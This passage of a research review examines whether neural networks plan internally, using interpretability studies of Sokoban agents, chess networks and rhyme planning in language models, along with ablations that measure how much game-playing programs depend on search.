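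The agent also gave itself more time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved about 60 per cent faster during them than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Like the version of Thinker that learned when to end its search, this agent had learned by trial and error to give up some reward for more computation.

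Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network searched, but had low confidence in this conclusion. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations. The network's benefit from extra time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

In the group's next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one activation for every square. They classed 59 as "path channels", in which a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

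The plan grows through the weights between these channels, which copy an activation to the next square in the direction of the push. Other weights let the route turn. The network has therefore learned part of a transition model, and it uses this model when it plans. Recovering a model from an agent's values doesn't show whether the agent uses it. A wall produces negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the last few steps and leaves room for another route, a simple kind of backtracking.

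To see how the agent chooses between routes, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where one box had two equally good routes (down then right, or right then down). Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active, so the agent normally relies on these weights to choose.

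This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a comparison of routes, but the agent does not seem to compare them by reward. Each step costs reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the activations do not get weaker with length. The agent usually chooses a shorter route because it connects the box to the target sooner. Choosing the route that connects first works in Sokoban, where every target is worth the same. It would fail in the small maze, because both routes end after two moves and would connect at the same time, although one is worth 8 and the other 3.6.

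Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether an agent that selects among competing routes counts as one depends on how strictly we define "optimise". The competition does show that a model-free agent can represent alternative courses of action and eliminate all but one before it acts.

### Looking ahead in chess

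Leela Chess Zero is an engine built to win at chess, unlike the Sokoban agents, which researchers trained for experiments on planning. Like AlphaZero, it combines tree search with a network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single *forward pass*, one run from input to output through 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move at the square where the piece would land.

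The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each has one winning line, which starts with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, called the third move. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered board on which the network's preferred move changed but the weaker version's hardly did. They ran the network on the original board and replaced its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If this *activation patching* makes the network less confident of the right move, the replaced activations held information that the network needed.

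In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent, while patching the most sensitive of the squares that played no special part in the puzzle reduced them by only 0.55. One component in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

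This is strong evidence of prediction and control. It doesn't show revision, because information can build up and move between squares without replacing an earlier plan. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for comparison. They also chose puzzles that demand foresight, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

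Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could identify the seventh move better than chance, but with low accuracy, and the network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit there. The effects varied greatly with the pattern of squares in the puzzle and whether checkmate was near.

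Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles chosen for this purpose, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to play the first move of another. This suggests that it compares lines, but a network without search could also switch, because its move probabilities must add up to 1. When the probability of one move falls, others rise, and the second choice may become the most likely. The evidence would be stronger if disturbing a square late in the second line made that line's first move less likely while the first line stayed intact.

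A network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles it calls "forgotten", to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Look-ahead can therefore determine the move in some positions but not others, so finding it inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

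### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes, and a writer who doesn't think of that word until the last moment may be unable to fit it in. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhyme in advance, at the line break, and then writes towards it. They supported this by intervening on the model's activations, which gives evidence that those activations control what the model writes as well as predict it.

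Later tests on other models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 openly available models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if information about the rhyme appears at the end of the first line and the words in the middle of the second line help the model reach that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of such implicit planning across its models.

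*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could predict the rhyme word well from activations at the last word of the first line and at the line break. The result at the last word is expected, since that word determines what will rhyme. The signal at the line break is more interesting and appeared only in larger models. This is evidence of prediction, which the paper describes as a hint of planning.

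Evidence of control at the line break is weaker. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, describes larger models that begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, such a model retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applies the Anthropic team's type of intervention to open models and finds that altering activations at the line break did not change the rhyme in any pair of lines tested. It used tools that break activations down into features, such as one that promotes a certain rhyme word. The paper warns that this method can only reveal a plan visible through such features.

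These findings are compatible, though they come from different models and methods. The sound of the first line may be readable at the line break but not affect the second line until much later. A model that works this way would rhyme well without planning the line. Even if two rhyme words were active at once, the model would not be comparing them unless it chose between them by how well it could lead up to each.

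### Reasoning in writing

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, trying approaches and abandoning them as they go. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of plan with the way DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning. If we take the text at face value, such models reach all four levels. In the small maze, a model might write 3.6 for "left" and 8 for "right", and therefore go right.

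The text alone doesn't show that this comparison produced the choice. The model may have selected "right" before it wrote anything and then generated figures to match. A researcher can test this by editing the text, for instance by changing 3.6 to 9.6, and letting the model continue. If it now goes left, the written comparison controls its choice. If it still goes right, either it corrected the figure, which the researcher has to check by reading the continuation, or something other than the written comparison controls its choice.

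Written steps are good evidence about a model's search only where changing them changes its answer, and even then they cannot rule out further planning in the activations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme at the line break, that choice has not yet appeared in its text, and Leela's network looks ahead without writing at all.

### How much search fits into one pass

The table grades the studies that looked inside a network.

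| Study | Prediction | Revision | Control | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggested by maps of the plan |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Looked for, not found |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: routes compete, but not by reward |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Not tested |
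| Cruz, chess | Yes, faintly by the seventh move | Not shown | Yes, varying with the puzzle | Reported, but open to another reading |
| Lindsey and colleagues, rhymes | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Later work on rhymes | Yes, mostly in larger models | Not shown | Disputed at the line break | Not shown |

Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, expects strong search to be difficult inside a network whose forward pass has a fixed length. Each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the search can take.

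The strongest evidence of search comes from the DRC agent, which largely escapes this limit on sequential computation. Each move allows only nine layers of computation in sequence, but the agent keeps its activations and can continue computing from them at the next move. It needs more computation for longer corridors and walks in circles to get it, as we would expect from Millidge's argument. A language model that reasons in writing gets round the limit in a similar way, because each new token gives it another pass that can use everything it has written so far.

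Leela's network cannot do this, and its look-ahead fades at about the seventh move. It could not hold a full tree of that depth in any case, so it can only follow a few promising lines. If every position offered 30 moves, the tree would have about 22 billion leaves, while the network's main stream of activations holds 49,152 numbers after each layer.

A network can still do some planning in one fixed pass. Bush and colleagues found evidence of it in a Sokoban agent with a feedforward network, which keeps nothing from one move to the next, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that controlled another Sokoban agent's actions. A network can also plan with fewer layers by working on many squares at once and from both ends of a route. If each layer added one square at each end, seven layers could complete a path of 14 squares. As far as these studies go, Millidge's expectation holds for strong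 search, but a network that answers in one pass may still look ahead to some extent.

More time does not guarantee deeper search either. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their agent to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however long it waited. In a later paper, they multiplied the weights that extend a route by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable, and the agent solved a level 40 squares wide.

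## Measuring how much performance depends on search

Finding a plan inside a network doesn't show how much its success depends on planning, because the network may do nearly as well without the plan. If the search is a separate procedure, as in AlphaZero, a tester can measure this dependence directly by keeping the trained network fixed, varying the amount of search from none upwards, and comparing the results on problems both similar to and different from those in training.

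The small maze shows why the test needs both kinds of problem. Suppose the agent has learned the exact values, then sees someone empty C and corrects its model.

| Steps of search before each move | Total reward, familiar maze | Total reward, C empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −1 |
| 1 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 |

Search doesn't improve performance in the familiar maze. After the change, it improves performance by 4.6, but only if the search reaches C. A one-step search stops at B, where the agent still uses the old value of 10.

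If search helps only on unfamiliar problems, that supports Cannell's claim about novel situations, though Byrnes already granted that model-based methods may do better there. If search also helps a lot on familiar problems, the agent's values are poor estimates of consequences even where it trained, and Byrnes's description of a Q-value fits that agent badly. If search helps on neither, the values have carried over to the new problems and Cannell's claim fails for that agent. The tester must first check that the search had a good model, because search with a bad model wouldn't help either.

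### Go, and a program that learns its own model

Researchers usually report the strength of game programs as *Elo ratings*. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable.

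AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 and its network without search a rating of 3,055. The Elo formula implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though this extrapolates far beyond any games played. The comparison shows that search mattered a great deal when the program was choosing moves, but it doesn't measure what search had contributed during training.

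In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these contributions in MuZero, a DeepMind program that resembles AlphaZero but learns its own model. They used eight tasks: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Sokoban, three video games and control of three simulated bodies. They scaled scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

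| Where the program searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the test | 100 |

In the median task, a program that trained with search but acted without it kept about nine tenths of its performance, but the results varied widely between tasks. Without search in the test, the share of Go games won against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72 to 40 per cent. The score for swinging up a double pendulum fell to a third of its value with search, while the score in the video game Hero did not fall.

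Programs that searched only two steps ahead during training learned reasonably good policies, even for Go and Sokoban. Deeper search trees improved performance in four of the eight tasks and worsened it in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman.

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how much trained agents searched, without training them further, in every task except Go. The usual 10 to 50 simulations improved performance by 7.4 percentage points over no search. Performance with 625 simulations was 4.7 points worse than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. When an exact simulator replaced the learned model, more search mostly helped, but typically by only about 2 points.

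Even with an exact simulator, agents did far worse with a search that tried every action without guidance from the policy. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value gave much worse results than following the policy alone. The value network had learned mainly from positions that the policy reaches, so its errors were probably larger elsewhere. A planner that picks the highest estimate will also tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

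In the test closest to Cannell's claim, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then played in new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance fell sharply beyond that. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even then the agents did much worse than those trained directly on the test mazes.

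This counts against a strong version of the claim, that a planner copes with new situations simply because it can explore them. In the small maze, two steps of search reach the end of the run. When a game continues past the search depth, the planner has to rely on learned values at the edge of the tree, which may also be wrong in the new maze.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built the equivalent of a Q-table for chess. They took positions from 10 million online games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion values, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values, and it plays the move with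 the highest predicted value.

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training values. Ratings may not be comparable between the two groups of opponents, and programs don't resign lost positions as people do. Programs may also punish mistakes more severely. Strong players who studied the network's games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder.

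Rare blunders can make search look more important than it is for most choices. Suppose a network without search plays as well as the same network with search on 99 moves in 100, but makes a losing mistake on the remaining one. It will make at least one such mistake in 33 per cent of 40-move games. If search only prevented these mistakes, the two versions would have very different results despite agreeing on almost every move. Testers should therefore report how often the two versions choose different moves, as well as which one wins.

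The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It might predict a nearly 100 per cent chance of winning for several moves, and since it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between different ways of forcing mate. With a discount factor below 1, a quicker mate would have had a higher value, but the network would still have needed to predict small differences accurately. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move when the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent, so the rating is not quite that of a player that never searches.

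They also ran a tournament that included two self-taught programs with and without search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, looking one move ahead | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Full search adds 440 points to Leela's one-move version, enough to score about 93 per cent against it. Ruoss and colleagues class the method in the middle column as playing without search, but the program must generate the position after each legal move and compare these positions, which is a search one step deep. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that even a one-step search chooses moves better than policy networks do.

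The versions also used different amounts of computation. AlphaZero's policy network took 4.5 milliseconds to choose a move, while its search with 400 simulations took 293 milliseconds. A fairer comparison would give the player without search a larger network that takes as long as the search. But time alone does not explain the gap. Leela's one-move version evaluated the moves one after another, so it took as long as the full search, and it was still much weaker.

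It is hard to be sure that test positions are unfamiliar. Nearly 15 per cent of the positions in the main test set of Ruoss and colleagues were also in the training data, mostly from early in the game, though only 1.3 per cent of their puzzle positions were. A new position can also closely resemble an old one. *Fischer random chess*, or Chess960, provides a harder test by shuffling the pieces on the back rows before the game. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. They did not report results for the same network with search, so the drop shows that its values carried over badly, but not how much search would have helped.

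In another experiment, networks learned from equal amounts of data to predict either Stockfish's values for moves or only its preferred move. The network that learned values was about 250 points stronger. This fits Byrnes's distinction between estimating results and merely having a move for each position. Ruoss and colleagues suspect a simpler explanation, that a value for a position or move carries more information than the best move alone.

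*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports matching earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela and plays without search. The same network also made the full Leela engine stronger, and engines of this kind finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments. Better learned values have therefore improved search in chess without making it unnecessary.

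### Search outside and inside a language model

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on written records of board games. Given a position, it writes the legal moves with a value for each. It can also write the position that a move leads to, so it can act as the model for its own search. In *external search*, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and gets everything it needs from the language model. (In Hex, a game engine supplied the rules.)

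The ratings below use a separate scale for each game, on which a plain tree search with random rollouts has 0.

| Simulations | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | – | – |

The same method depends on search much more in some games than in others. With 500 simulations, search accounts for more than three quarters of the program's lead over the plain tree search in Connect Four, but only about a seventh in chess. The exact shares are uncertain because the versions without search in Connect Four and Hex used a cruder way of reading the model's values, which lowered the rating by 50 points when used in chess.

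Search adds 324 points in Chess960, about as much as the 340 it adds in ordinary chess. The model had trained on Chess960, so this is not evidence that search fails to help in unfamiliar positions. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues matched the model in ordinary chess but was 70 points behind in Chess960, perhaps because it had not trained on Chess960.

For *internal search*, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on search trees written out as text. In a single reply, the model writes a tree of the requested depth and width and chooses a move. In one position, its first estimates favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move after following its three best candidates one step further. It played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. A tester can therefore vary the search even though no separate program carries it out.

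### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the extent to which additional training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones saved copies of the agents at many stages of training, then tested copies with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

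On a 9 by 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search computation to play equally well. An agent that needed 225 units of search computation per move would need about 15 after ten times the training, and about 1 after a hundred times. This trade-off ends when the search tree contains only one position. Jones had expected search to require much less computation than training, since search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

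Within this range, learned estimates and search can substitute for each other, which fits Byrnes's view that both anticipate consequences. But the rules and the board stayed the same between training and test, so this may not hold after a change like emptying C.

A similar experiment is possible with reasoning models if users can limit how much the model writes before it answers. The tester keeps the weights fixed and measures how the score changes with the limit. A higher score at a higher limit would show that extra computation helps, but not that search does. The model might have used the extra text to do arithmetic, recall a fact or check an answer it had already chosen. To isolate search, a tester could compare scores when the model works through alternative actions with scores when it writes the same amount without doing so. Results from the model of Schultz and colleagues are easier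 to interpret because its additional text is a larger search tree.

More written reasoning does not necessarily produce strong play either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors knew in April 2026, no language model had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in language.

### Values that store past search

In these studies, the strong players that don't search learned from programs that do. As *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* explains, AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the moves that the full program selects using tree search. The chess transformer learned from Stockfish 16, and the model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) learned from Stockfish 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network that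 plays at grandmaster level without search, but Leela's networks train on games that the program plays against itself using tree search. Jones's agents also used search throughout their training.

These networks' values store the results of earlier searches, like those of the noughts-and-crosses program that runs minimax the night before a match, so their good play doesn't show that search was never needed. The MuZero results suggest how large this effect can be. Search during training raised the median score by about 44 points, and search at the moment of choice raised it by about a further 10.

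Letting an engine search for longer does not always improve a network trained on its evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds to estimate each value and trained a small network on the results. The network solved between 83 and 85 per cent of puzzles at every time limit, and its score did not rise steadily with search time. Something else, perhaps the size of the network or the amount of data, seems to have limited what it could learn.

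One can reply that the network still does not run a search when it chooses. In the maze, suppose a planner fills in one agent's Q-values and another agent learns the same values from experience. If someone empties C, both agents go right and get −1, so the source of the values does not affect how well either agent can respond to the change.

Cannell's objection was about what an agent can explore when it meets something new. The chess transformer has no search procedure, yet it plays well in positions it has never seen. If a new position under the old rules counts as novel, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents without a search procedure cannot evaluate long-term consequences in novel situations. Cannell could answer that the network may search internally, since Cruz and others found look-ahead inside a chess network. He could also count a situation as novel only if the rules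 change, and the evidence for learned values is much weaker there.

How an agent learned its values matters more if we ask whether it could have learned them without planning. That history also supports Byrnes's position, because a value copied from a search is plainly an estimate of consequences that a program worked out. To find out whether an agent needs search at some point in its training, researchers need agents that trained without it. One such agent, the model-free Sokoban agent of Guez and colleagues, solved nearly all ordinary levels. By contrast, the version of MuZero that used search only to choose actions during training scored zero in Sokoban. Whether an agent needs search to learn good values therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the game.
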